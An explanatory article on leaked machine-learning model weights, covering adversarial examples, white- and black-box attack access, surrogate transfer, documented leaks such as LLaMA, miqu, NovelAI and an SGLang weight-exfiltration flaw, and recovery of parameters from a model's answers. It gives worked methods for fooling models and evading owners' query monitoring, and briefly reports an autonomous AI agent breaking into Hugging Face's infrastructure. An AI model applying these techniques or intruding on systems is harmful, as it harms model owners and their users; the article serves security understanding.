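# Leaked model weights and architectures: how exposed parameters let attackers reproduce predictions and build attacks

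## Weights, architecture and levels of attacker knowledge

A parameter leak occurs when a machine-learning model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, reach someone the owner did not intend to have them. In a neural network, most parameters are called weights. The parameters and the model's architecture, the structure they fill, together determine the model's output for every possible input. An outsider who has both can run the model on a private computer, calculate how the output responds to each part of an input, and use that calculation to design inputs that cause the model to make mistakes.

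Many owners keep the model on their own servers and provide only its answers. A customer of a speech-to-text service uploads a recording and receives a transcript, and a shopper who pays by card learns only whether the payment went through. People can still attack these models, but it takes more effort. How much a leak matters therefore depends on how much easier the parameters make the attack.

### What a trained model consists of

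The smallest working piece of a neural network is a single artificial neuron. Take one that judges whether a short slice of sound contains a voice, from two measurements that each run from 0 to 1: loudness, x₁, and hiss, x₂. The neuron multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds a constant, the bias:

s = 4·x₁ − 6·x₂ + 1

It then converts the score s to a value between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The output is "voice" when p exceeds 0.5, which happens whenever s is above zero. A slice with loudness 0.6 and hiss 0.5 gives s = 2.4 − 3 + 1 = 0.4 and p ≈ 0.60, so the output is "voice".

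The parameters here are 4, −6 and 1. Training set them by adjusting arbitrary starting values until the outputs matched a set of labelled recordings. The architecture is everything else, namely the two inputs and the single neuron, which computes a weighted sum and then applies a logistic curve. Someone who knows only the architecture has the formula without its three parameter values, while someone who has only the values must still work out where each one goes in the formula. In practice, though, a file of weights often reveals much of the architecture, because the numbers are stored in labelled blocks whose sizes match the network's layers.

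A speech recogniser built on a deep network has many layers of such neurons and millions of weights. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a chapter of the AI Exchange, an open guide from a software-security foundation, notes that model parameters make no sense to the human eye. Calculus can still show how the score changes with each input. In the small neuron, raising the loudness by 0.01 raises s by 0.04, and raising the hiss by 0.01 lowers s by 0.06. The list of these rates, here (4, −6), is the gradient of the score. In a deep network, backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards through the layers. *Security and Privacy of AI* (Cavallaro and De Cristofaro, 2023) points out that training and attack both rely on this procedure. Training uses it to find how the error changes with each parameter, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and finds how the error changes with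 each input value.

A decision tree is a very different object. Suppose a payment company screens card payments with three questions:

- Is the amount above €900? If not, go to the question about attempts; if so, go to the question about the account.
- Did the card have more than 4 payment attempts in the past hour? If not, the fraud score is 0.02; if so, 0.71.
- Is the account younger than 30 days? If not, the fraud score is 0.10; if so, 0.93.

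The company blocks any payment that scores above 0.5. The parameters of this tree are the features it tests (amount, attempts, account age), the thresholds (900, 4, 30) and the values at its four end points, or leaves. The branching shape alone, one test with two more below it, corresponds to an architecture. Parameters and architecture are less distinct here than in a network, because training usually determines a tree's shape as well.

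OWASP's remark about the human eye doesn't apply to a tree this small, because anyone who obtains it can read it. The gradient is useless here. Moving the amount from €950 to €951 doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero, as it is everywhere except at the thresholds, where the output jumps. An attacker can therefore work from a leaked tree by reading it, instead of calculating gradients as they would with a leaked network.

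### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output. The alteration is called a perturbation. The voice detector's gradient is positive for loudness and negative for hiss, so an attacker can lower the score by reducing loudness and increasing hiss. A perturbation of −0.05 in loudness and +0.05 in hiss changes the slice (0.6, 0.5) to (0.55, 0.55). The score becomes 2.2 − 3.3 + 1 = −0.1, p falls to about 0.475, and the output changes to "no voice".

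Goodfellow and colleagues applied the same step to photographs, in the most reproduced picture of the field, which the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints: a classifier labels a photograph "panda", and after a change that a viewer does not notice, it labels the photograph "gibbon". Their recipe, the fast gradient sign method, is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

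where x is the original input, L the loss (the measure of error that training tried to make small), ∇ₓL the gradient of that loss with respect to the input, and ε the size of the step. Every input value moves by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the error. The attacker can also aim for a particular wrong answer, by moving against the gradient of the loss for the desired label; attacks of that kind are targeted, and attacks that accept any wrong answer are untargeted.

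Such small steps are enough because their effects add up. In the neuron, two steps of 0.05 moved the score by 0.05 × (4 + 6) = 0.5. With 10,000 inputs and weights of size 1, steps of only 0.001 would move the score by 10. Deep networks are not simple sums, but *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that designers make them behave in nearly linear ways so that they are easy to train, and that this leaves them open to the same attack. One of the paper's networks misclassified 89.4% of the examples made by this method, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The paper treats the success of a method that needs so little computation as evidence for its explanation. That explanation is probably incomplete. Another is that models rely on image features that do predict the label but mean nothing to human perception.

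### White-box, grey-box and black-box access

The fast gradient sign method uses the model's gradient, which is computed from its parameters. Attacker knowledge is therefore one of the main ways to classify attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes three levels. White-box attackers have full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture and the training settings. Black-box attackers know little or nothing about the system, though they may be able to send inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between and may, for example, know the architecture but not the parameters.

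The taxonomy is not quite consistent on the case that matters most for leaks, an attacker who has the model and its parameters but not the training data. Most people who obtain a file of weights are in this position. The general definitions call them grey-box attackers, but the chapter on adversarial examples describes a white-box attacker as someone with full knowledge of the architecture and parameters, without mentioning training data. The chapter's definition fits better because running a model and computing its gradient don't require training data. For the voice detector, a white-box attacker therefore has the whole formula, including its numbers. A grey-box attacker has the formula with numbers missing, or knows which public model the owner started from. A black-box attacker can send in (0.6, 0.5) and see the output.

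Cavallaro and De Cristofaro, like OWASP, use the terms perfect, partial and zero knowledge for the same scale. A parameter leak makes the white-box assumptions true in practice, though Vassilev and colleagues call them very strong and say that researchers study them mainly to test systems against the worst case.

Black-box access comes in two levels, depending on what the model returns for each query (an input sent to the model).

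With score-based access, the attacker sees confidence values, which are enough to estimate the gradient. The voice detector returns 0.599 for (0.6, 0.5) and 0.608 for (0.61, 0.5), so confidence rises by roughly 0.96 per unit of loudness at that point. One more query gives the rate for hiss. The method is crude, and the number of queries grows with the size of the input. Estimating the gradient once for a second of sound recorded at 16,000 samples per second would take 16,001 queries, while an attacker who has the parameters can compute it with one backward pass.

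With decision-based access, the attacker sees only the model's final answer, such as a label or a speech recogniser's transcript. Both of those queries would return "voice" and reveal nothing about the slope. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) focuses on this category because deployed systems rarely show their scores, and it introduces the Boundary Attack. The attack starts from an input that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise. At each step it tries a random sideways move and a small move towards the original image, and it keeps the result only if the output is still wrong. The image drifts towards the original along the border between right and wrong answers. On 250 photographs and the classifier VGG-19, the median perturbation (as a mean squared change) was 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ and 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ for two attacks that used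 the gradient.

A patient attacker can still find very small perturbations when the parameters, and even the scores, are hidden, but doing so takes more queries. Vassilev and colleagues say recent methods typically need under 1,000 queries, while OWASP's *Input threats* estimates thousands for an attacker who knows nothing about the model. Both figures are rough, and the actual number depends on the model and on how small the change has to be.

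### Surrogates and transfer

An attacker can avoid most of those queries by using a surrogate model, which the attacker holds and uses in place of the target to prepare attacks. For example, someone who wants to fool a car's traffic-sign recogniser can train another recogniser on public photographs of signs and compute gradients on that. An adversarial example made on the surrogate is said to transfer if it also fools the target.

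Adversarial examples transfer between models often enough to be a practical threat. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) trained surrogates for two commercial classifiers with only 800 queries to the target model. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial examples made on the surrogates, and Google's misclassified 88.94%. The surrogate doesn't have to be the same kind of model as the target, and the pairings they tested included decision trees.

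Attacks are usually thought to transfer between models because models trained for the same task learn similar decision boundaries. Transfer is generally more likely to succeed when the surrogate resembles the target in structure and complexity, and OWASP describes the target model itself as the ultimate surrogate. An attacker with a leaked copy therefore doesn't have to rely on a similar model, at least as long as the owner still runs the one that leaked.

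### How parameters get out

*Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), published by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, defines model disclosure as a leak of a model's internals, "i.e. parameter values". The leak can result from human error or from hiring an outside firm whose security is too weak. ENISA divides a model's life into ten stages, from design to monitoring in use, and lists the threat in seven of them. It treats attacks that learn about a model by querying it as a separate threat, called "oracle", though it notes in a footnote that they could count as a form of disclosure.

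The OWASP AI Exchange classifies model leaks by where the attacker gets in. In a development-time leak, someone takes the parameters or architecture from the development environment through insider access, a compromised repository or badly protected storage. In a runtime leak, which OWASP covers under *Runtime conventional security threats*, the attacker breaks into the live system, where the parameters are stored in program files and memory. The same heading includes side-channel attacks, which infer details of the model from traces such as response times, power use or electromagnetic emissions.

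In extraction through use, the attacker collects many of the model's inputs and outputs and trains a new model to imitate it, without needing to break in. OWASP calls this model exfiltration, but NIST's term, model extraction, is more common. While a direct leak can provide an exact copy, imitation typically produces an approximation that is good enough for preparing adversarial examples but, in OWASP's judgement, usually too coarse for attacks that depend on the model's finer detail.

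### What the owner of a closed model controls

As long as outsiders have only black-box access, every experiment they run passes through the owner's system. The owner can limit how many queries a customer sends and set a price for each one. In an OWASP example, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about a week at one query per minute, which gives the owner time to notice it. At one cent per query, the same attack would cost $100. The owner can log who sent each query, look for long runs of nearly identical inputs (the usual sign of a search for adversarial examples), and block the account. The owner can also round the confidence values in the output or withhold them.

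These measures are imperfect. Attackers open several accounts to get round a limit, and honest customers who test a product systematically can look like attackers. Still, each measure makes the search harder. An attacker with a copy of the parameters avoids all of them during the search, because the experiments run on the attacker's own machine, where the owner can't count or log them. The owner sees only the finished input. Measures that apply at that point, such as checks on who may use the service or on whether an input looks manipulated, remain as effective as before.

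Weights that the owner has published give an attacker the same technical access as leaked ones. In both cases the attacker can read the parameters, compute gradients and experiment unseen. OWASP lists both a stolen target model and a freely downloaded one as possible surrogates. Experiments on openly released models are therefore good evidence of what an attacker could do with a leaked one. The two cases differ in law and in the owner's planning, since a developer who publishes weights has deliberately given up control over queries, while the victim of a leak may still rely on that control.

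## Documented leaks of model parameters

Model files have leaked through trusted recipients, break-ins and apps on people's own phones, and a flaw reported in 2026 could expose them on badly configured servers. The city of Rotterdam gave its welfare-fraud model to journalists who asked for it. In all these cases, the outsider copies an existing file and doesn't have to rebuild the model from its outputs or from hardware signals. The cases differ widely in how much of the model got out and whether the owner was still running it.

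### Restricted sharing

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It published the architecture but gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved case by case. On 3 March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and CyberScoop reported that it spread quickly across the internet. The link was for a torrent, in which everyone who downloads the file also shares pieces of it with others, so the owner cannot stop the sharing by taking down a central copy.

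According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary model had leaked to the public. Whoever posted the link presumably had approved access or knew someone who did, but Meta did not publicly identify who did it. A spokesperson said the company aimed to share such models with researchers and that its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Meta later sent takedown notices over tools that helped people download the weights. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risks beforehand. In July, Meta released a successor, Llama 2, whose weights almost anyone could download, so the secrecy might well have ended within months even without the leak.

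The known consequences of the LLaMA leak are mostly ordinary use. Within about a week, hobbyists had a compressed version running on laptops. Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, a LLaMA variant they had trained further to follow instructions. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted the irony that the Stanford team was withholding Alpaca's weights while it talked to Meta, whereas bad actors would simply use the leaked copy. Alpaca is therefore good evidence of what people could do with the weights, but not of harm from the leak. Meta also wasn't selling access to a closed LLaMA service at the time, so an attacker with the copy had no obvious target.

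The Mistral leak of January 2024 comes closer to the situation that worries owners, because Mistral, a French AI company, did sell access to closed models. An anonymous user posted a language model with 70 billion parameters under the name "miqu", and people who tried it guessed that it came from Mistral. Arthur Mensch, the company's chief executive, confirmed this within days. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes him blaming an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. Mensch described the model as an old one, which Mistral had trained from Llama 2 to start work quickly with a few customers. He doesn't seem to have demanded its removal, and on the page hosting the file he suggested that the poster might consider attribution.

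The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that the leaked model, even if old, matched or beat Mixtral in most early tests by enthusiasts. Mixtral was then the strongest model whose weights Mistral had published. On one benchmark, only GPT-4 did better than the leaked model.

The leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that lets an owner recognise a file. It was also quantised, meaning it stored each weight with fewer digits to save memory. Seventy billion weights take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but only 35 at 4 bits. The rounding changes the model slightly, which affects attacks.

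Suppose the owner's detector has the exact weights 4.13 and −5.88 and a bias of 1.06, while the leaked copy has the rounded values 4, −6 and 1. The attacker starts from the slice (0.6, 0.5) and, as before, lowers the loudness and raises the hiss by 0.05. On the copy the score falls to −0.1 and the output changes to "no voice". On the original the score is

4.13·0.55 − 5.88·0.55 + 1.06 ≈ 0.10

and the output is still "voice". The attacker had the right direction but stopped too soon. With steps of 0.07 the original's score falls to about −0.10 and the attack works there too. So an attacker with a quantised copy should aim for a comfortable margin instead of the smallest perturbation that fools the copy. Real networks have many layers in which rounding errors can build up, but a model that still performs well after rounding has probably kept most of its behaviour.

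### Break-ins

NovelAI is a subscription service for writing stories and generating pictures, run by the US company Anlatan. In early October 2022, days after it launched its image generator, intruders broke into its code repositories, including its GitHub account. Stolen files soon appeared on 4chan, including source code and the image models, which NovelAI had made by further training Stable Diffusion, an image model with public weights.

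Anlatan, the company behind NovelAI, announced the breach and tried to have the copies removed. In a takedown notice to GitHub, it complained that a user was distributing "our model and development code" for the second time, and described the purpose of the repositories as software piracy. Takedowns can make a file harder to find, but they don't remove copies from people's own computers, and hobbyists kept running the image models at home and blending them with other models. As with LLaMA, the documented damage was mainly commercial, since people could now get for free what NovelAI charged for.

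An attacker who has the owner's code as well as the weights can see how the blocks of weights connect and how to prepare the input. NovelAI had started from a public model, Stable Diffusion, so anyone familiar with that model already knew most of the architecture.

In October 2026 another break-in exposed at least parts of some models. Fireworks AI runs AI models, mostly open ones, for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October it found that an outsider was using its internal credentials. Its first bulletin reported no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, but on 9 November the company said the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes this update. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), a security engineer's account,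 gives the last item as "incomplete model weights".

In a second intrusion, on 24 October, an outsider exploited a security failure at a cloud provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and ran an unauthorised program there. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. The business magazine Inc. Russia lists model weights among the data exposed. Fireworks hired investigators from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, informed the police and notified the customers concerned. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the company also began revoking compromised credentials. By mid-November, Fireworks had not explained how the intruder first obtained its credentials.

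Fireworks also has not explained what "incomplete" means, which greatly affects how much the weights would help an attacker. A thief who took the voice detector's two weights but not its bias would still have the full gradient, (4, −6), and would know which way to push each input. The thief would lack only the point at which the output changes, and could find it with a few queries. In a deep network, a missing layer is a bigger obstacle because backpropagation has to pass through every layer between the output and the input.

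Companies often store a further-trained model as a small file of changes to a public parent model. A thief with this file could download the parent for free and combine the two to get the complete model. "Incomplete models" could therefore mean anything from useless fragments to files that are enough to rebuild the full model.

The thieves were probably after access to language models rather than the weights themselves. Fireworks links the activity to a criminal group that sells such access, a trade known as LLMjacking. Greig cites Google investigators who have seen such groups run up more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. Most of the known harm to Fireworks' customers came from exposed data and credentials. According to David, the attacker read driver's licence data that Uber had placed in a cloud environment for its vendor. At Cursor, which makes a coding tool, exposed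 credentials led to a tampered software extension that the company's marketplace served for about 11 hours. Neither incident required model weights, and no public report describes an attack prepared with the stolen models.

### Models shipped to users' devices

A company that wants its model to work without an internet connection has to put the parameters on the user's device. In March 2019 Google did this with the speech recogniser in Gboard, its phone keyboard. This lets users dictate offline and keeps their recordings on the phone, but it also gives them a copy of the weights.

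Google Research had described the architecture in *An All-Neural On-Device Speech Recognizer*. The model has three connected networks. An encoder processes the sound, a prediction network keeps track of the text produced so far, and a joint network combines their outputs to choose the next symbol, which then goes back into the prediction network. The encoder has eight layers and the prediction network has two. Each layer has 2,048 units, followed by a projection that reduces their output to 640 numbers.

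An outsider can estimate the number of weights from this description alone. The layers are of a type called LSTM, in which every unit computes four weighted sums. Each sum takes in 640 numbers from the layer below and 640 from the layer's own previous output. The projection adds 2,048 × 640 weights, so one layer has

4 × 2,048 × (640 + 640) + 2,048 × 640 ≈ 11.8 million weights

and ten layers have about 118 million. (The first encoder layer is a little different, because its input is sound.) The estimate fits the size Google gave for the uncompressed model, 450 megabytes, which at four bytes per weight comes to about 112 million. Someone who opens an unlabelled file can use the same arithmetic in reverse, because a block with 2,048 × 640 numbers is probably a projection.

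Within days of Google's announcement, a hobbyist began reverse engineering the Gboard app. In *Reverse engineering GBoard apk to learn how to read the models*, biemster (2019) calls this a first attempt at reverse engineering an Android app. The hobbyist used a standard tool, and much of its output was readable text. The hobbyist already had the model files in a zip archive, and searched the text for the files' names and other likely words to learn how the app read them. Loading the files was fairly easy, but connecting the networks correctly took longer.

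Hobbyists eventually got round the problem with a speech library that Google had built for desktop computers. The library ran the phone's models unmodified, so they had working dictation on a PC before they fully understood the model. Having the file is therefore not quite the same as having white-box access. At that stage an attacker could send the recogniser unlimited recordings without being logged, but could not yet compute a gradient. That would require rebuilding the network in software that supports backpropagation, which mostly takes time when the architecture is published and there is a working copy to compare against.

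Whether this counts as a leak is debatable, because Google intended the file to be on the phone but presumably didn't intend the owner to extract it. Google doesn't appear to have responded publicly. Researchers also obtained Apple's NeuralHash and the Cylance malware detector from shipped software.

Two large studies found that the practice was common and that the models were poorly protected. *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones* (Mengwei Xu and colleagues, 2019) examined 16,500 popular Android apps and found 211 that used deep learning. Developers had encrypted only about a fifth of the models. They had obfuscated about two fifths by removing or scrambling the names that make a model easy to interpret. Such obfuscation slows down an attacker but leaves the parameters unchanged and visible.

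*Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), by Zhichuang Sun and colleagues, examined 46,753 popular apps from American and Chinese app stores and identified 1,468 that contained machine-learning models. About 600 of these (41%) left their models unprotected, so anyone could copy them from the app package. Among the apps that did protect their models, the researchers extracted models from 66% by observing the apps as they ran, using fairly simple methods. Encryption has a basic weakness because the app must decrypt the weights before it can compute with them, which leaves them unencrypted in the memory of a device that the attacker controls.

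The recovered models were mostly commercial products. Some recognised faces or bank cards, some detected malware, and some checked that a camera was pointed at a live person and not a photograph. Several of these are security checks that an attacker would have a direct reason to fool. The percentages describe the app stores of several years ago and may have changed since, but the weakness comes from shipping the model inside the app, so a new app built the same way would also have it.

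### Exposed servers

Keeping the model on a server avoids this problem only if the server is secure. On 30 July 2026 CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, published a note on six vulnerabilities in SGLang, a free program that many organisations use to run language models. One of them, CVE-2026-15978, lets a remote attacker copy all of a model's weights.

The flaw is in the SGLang function that sends updated weights between machines. Organisations need such a function if they keep training a large model, which often runs on several graphics processors at once. The function can use NCCL, Nvidia's library for moving data between processors. If the operator has set no API keys (the passwords that programs use to identify themselves), the two network addresses that control the transfer accept commands from anyone who can reach them. An attacker can then make the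 server send the weights to a machine they choose.

Copying a model's weights is much faster than learning about the model through queries. A model of miqu's size at full precision takes up 140 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can carry in about 19 minutes. OWASP's example of an attack by queries took a week. Limits on the number of prompts would make no difference, because the attacker doesn't send any. The owner is most likely to notice the copying from a sudden increase in outgoing data, which OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-15978* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, recommends monitoring for.

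CVE-2026-15978 is a vulnerability, not a documented theft. When OpenCVE updated its entry on 4 August 2026, the flaw was not in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, and a standard forecasting score put the chance of exploitation in the near future below 1%. OpenCVE does record that someone has demonstrated the attack with a proof of concept and that attackers could automate it. The lack of reported cases is only moderately reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place and an operator who never set a key may not keep careful logs.

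The severity score is 7.5 out of 10, which counts as high. The attack needs no password or user mistake, but it only discloses information and doesn't alter the model or stop it from running. OSV's database entry, *CVE-2026-15978* (2026), lists SGLang versions up to 0.5.15 as affected. No patch existed when CERT/CC published its note, and its attempts to coordinate with the maintainers had failed. It advised operators to keep the service off untrusted networks and disable functions they didn't use.

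Setting a key is an obvious remedy, but it has to be done properly, because another of the six flaws discloses API keys when the operator has configured only an administrator's key. Others let an attacker run commands on the server, which could also give access to the same files. Many SGLang users run models such as Qwen or DeepSeek whose weights are already public, so a thief would gain little from those. An organisation that has trained a private version on its own data has more to lose.

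### Incidents without reported weight loss

News reports also use the word "leak" when outsiders gain access to a running model, which is very different from obtaining its parameters. In 2025, for example, an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accidentally published an API key. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025), the key gave access to at least 60 private language models, some of which xAI seems to have trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla. A security firm alerted the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April.

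Anyone who found the key could query models that were meant to be secret. That is serious, and it also allows model extraction, but xAI could end the access by revoking the key, which a company can't do with leaked weights.

The best-known case of 2026 involved Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release because of its skill at finding security flaws. In April, Anthropic was letting about 40 companies use it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. The group used the access of one member, who worked for an Anthropic contractor, and guessed where the model was from what they knew of Anthropic's earlier practices.

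Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" (Daily Sabah, *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*, 2026). The company had found no sign of intrusion into its core internal systems, according to Inc. Russia. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the group obtained the weights. Its members could use the model's abilities, which was the danger Anthropic had been trying to limit, but they could not compute gradients without a copy of the weights.

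In another Anthropic leak in 2026, the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, became public and people made thousands of copies. Futurism's *Rules For Thee* reports that the leak did not include the model's weights, unlike the NovelAI leak, which included both program code and models. The Claude Code source also does not contain the network's architecture. It does show how Anthropic's engineers get the model to work as an autonomous agent, including the instructions and tools around it, which could help someone build a rival product or look for flaws in the surrounding software.

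In July an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. Tampering would be a different problem from a leak, because the weights of those models are already public.

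When Hugging Face published its report, it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected any partner or customer data. The Fireworks case is a reason for some caution about such early statements. Fireworks also began by reporting no evidence of access to customers' models, but it revised that statement about a month later, and TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* reports both versions. There is no sign of a similar revision in the Anthropic incidents.

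### The cases compared

The access levels in this table describe what an outsider could do with the material, whether or not anyone is known to have used it for an attack.

| Case | Date | How it got out | What outsiders obtained | Resulting access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's offline speech recogniser | March 2019 | Shipped inside a phone app | Compressed weights; Google had published the architecture | Unlimited private queries, then white-box once someone rebuilds the network |
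| Models in mobile apps | Studies of 2019 and 2021 | Shipped with weak or no protection | Weights and usually architecture | White-box in most cases |
| NovelAI | October 2022 | Break-in to code repositories | Image models and source code | White-box |
| LLaMA | March 2023 | Probably an approved recipient | Full weights; Meta had published the architecture | White-box |
| miqu (Mistral) | January 2024 | Employee of a customer | Quantised weights of an older model | White-box for the copy, a close surrogate for the original |
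| xAI key | March–April 2025 | Employee published a key | Use of at least 60 private models | Black-box, until the owner revokes the key |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Contractor's access and a guessed location | Use of the running model | Black-box |
| Claude Code | 2026 | Source code became public | Software around the model | None to the model's parameters |
| Hugging Face | July 2026 | Intrusion by an AI agent system | Internal datasets and credentials | No access to private weights reported |
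| SGLang, CVE-2026-15978 | Disclosed July 2026 | Server without API keys | No known theft; the flaw exposes all weights | White-box if someone exploits it |
| Fireworks AI | October 2026 | Misused credentials and a breached cloud provider | "Incomplete models" of some customers | Grey-box at least, depending on what is missing |

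## Recovering parameters from a model's answers and hardware signals

An outsider can sometimes work out a model's parameters without access to the file that stores them. Every answer depends on the parameters, so the answers to well-chosen inputs act as equations in which the parameters are the unknowns. The chip that runs the model also uses power and emits electromagnetic radiation in patterns that depend on the numbers it processes. Researchers have rebuilt small networks almost perfectly from their answers, but they have recovered at most one layer of a commercial language model this way.

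### Linear models

A linear model with d inputs has d + 1 parameters, one weight for each input plus the bias, so d + 1 queries are enough to find them all. Take the voice detector again, and suppose that a service returns its confidence p for any input. The attacker can undo the logistic function to get the score, s = ln(p/(1 − p)). Three queries then give three equations:

- Loudness 0 and hiss 0 return p = 0.7311, so s = 1. Only the bias contributes here, so b = 1.
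- Loudness 1 and hiss 0 return p = 0.9933, so s = 5. Then w₁ + b = 5 and w₁ = 4.
- Loudness 0 and hiss 1 return p = 0.0067, so s = −5. Then w₂ + b = −5 and w₂ = −6.

The attacker now has the whole model. Any other three inputs would also work unless they lie on one line, because one of the equations would then follow from the other two. Rounding the confidence to two decimals doesn't help the owner much, because the same queries would still give weights of 3.60 and −5.59 and a bias of 0.99, which are close enough to choose the direction of a perturbation.

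Tramèr and colleagues introduced this attack, along with a different algorithm for recovering decision trees, in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), and tested their methods on the prediction services of Amazon and BigML. According to *Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* (2017), they needed an average of 41 queries to copy models like the voice detector with no errors on the test inputs. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, calls this an equation-solving attack and says that the attacker has to know the architecture to set up the equations.

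Networks with hidden layers also give equations, but these multiply unknown weights by each other, so the attacker can't solve them with simple algebra.

### Kinks in a ReLU network

Many networks use the ReLU (rectified linear unit) function in place of the logistic curve. It leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If an outsider moves an input along a straight line and plots the output, the plot consists of straight pieces joined at kinks, where neurons switch on or off. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used these kinks to recover the weights, treating the task as code-breaking with the weights as the cipher's secret key.

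Suppose a network has two inputs and one hidden neuron:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 · max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5)

The attacker sees only the values of f and finds a kink at (0.5, 0.5), where the output is 0. Steps of 0.01 to either side along x₁ give outputs of 0.06 and 0, so the slope changes by 6. The same steps along x₂ give 0 and 0.03, a change of 3. The first weight is therefore twice the size of the second. When the attacker increases or decreases both inputs together, the slope changes by 3, which is the difference between 6 and 3 rather than their sum, so the weights have opposite signs and must be proportional to (2, −1) or (−2, 1). The attacker can then solve for the bias, because the neuron's weighted inputs and bias add up to zero at the kink.

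The true scale of the weights stays unknown, but it doesn't matter, because a neuron with weights (4, −2), a bias of −1 and an output multiplier of 1.5 computes exactly the same function. The attacker still has to choose between (2, −1) and (−2, 1), because the sign determines on which side of the kink the neuron is active. In this tiny network, the output is flat on the side where the neuron is inactive, which reveals the sign. In a larger network, other neurons add slope on both sides, so finding the sign takes a separate step.

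Once the attacker has the first layer, they can calculate its output for any input. They then treat the second layer as the first and repeat the procedure until they reach the last layer.

In the largest of these experiments, Carlini and his co-authors extracted a handwritten-digit recogniser with 100,480 parameters. The attack took about 3 million queries and less than an hour, and the copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 3 × 10⁻⁸. At one cent per query, the price in OWASP's example, the attack would have cost about $30,000. At one query per minute, it would have taken more than five years.

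For the method to work, the attacker must also know the architecture, be able to send any numbers as input and receive the raw scores, and the model must calculate with 64-bit precision. Most of the later work tries to remove one of these conditions or to attack deeper networks.

### Deeper networks

In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), Canales-Martínez and colleagues presented a fast way to recover the signs and applied it to an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues point out in *Navigating the Deep* (2025) that this experiment assumed the absolute values of the weights were already known. Attacks that also had to find those values had stalled after the third hidden layer.

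Liu and colleagues extracted eight hidden layers, but each had only eight neurons. They extracted two networks completely. The larger one classified small colour photographs, and they recovered 99.9% of the weights that can affect its output, but the copy was complete on only 73% of the input space. Nearly all of the network's roughly 25,000 weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover, so the 99.9% figure makes the copy look better than it is.

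This method cannot recover some of the missing weights, however many queries the attacker sends. To learn the weight between two neurons, the attacker needs a kink of the later neuron at a point where the earlier one is active. If the earlier neuron is inactive at every such kink, the weight never shows up in the measurements, though it may still affect the output on other inputs. One such weight in the attacked digit recogniser was in use on 11% of inputs.

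Attacking a deeper network also takes many more queries. The 2020 attack on a single hidden layer used about 30 queries per parameter, while this one used about 37,000.

Hiding the architecture doesn't necessarily stop the attack. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the attacker guesses the number of neurons in a layer, starting from one, and runs part of the extraction for each guess. This includes preparing inputs that should produce equal outputs if the layer is complete. The outputs don't match until the guess reaches the right number of neurons. The method recovered both the architecture and the parameters of every network tested, the largest of which had two hidden layers of 64 neurons.

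### Attacks that see only labels

An attacker who receives only labels can't measure slopes, but can use the boundary between two labels instead. In a ReLU network, this boundary is made of flat pieces and bends where a neuron switches on or off. The attacker can find points on the boundary by testing inputs on both sides, measure how each piece tilts, and work out a neuron's weights from several of the bends it causes.

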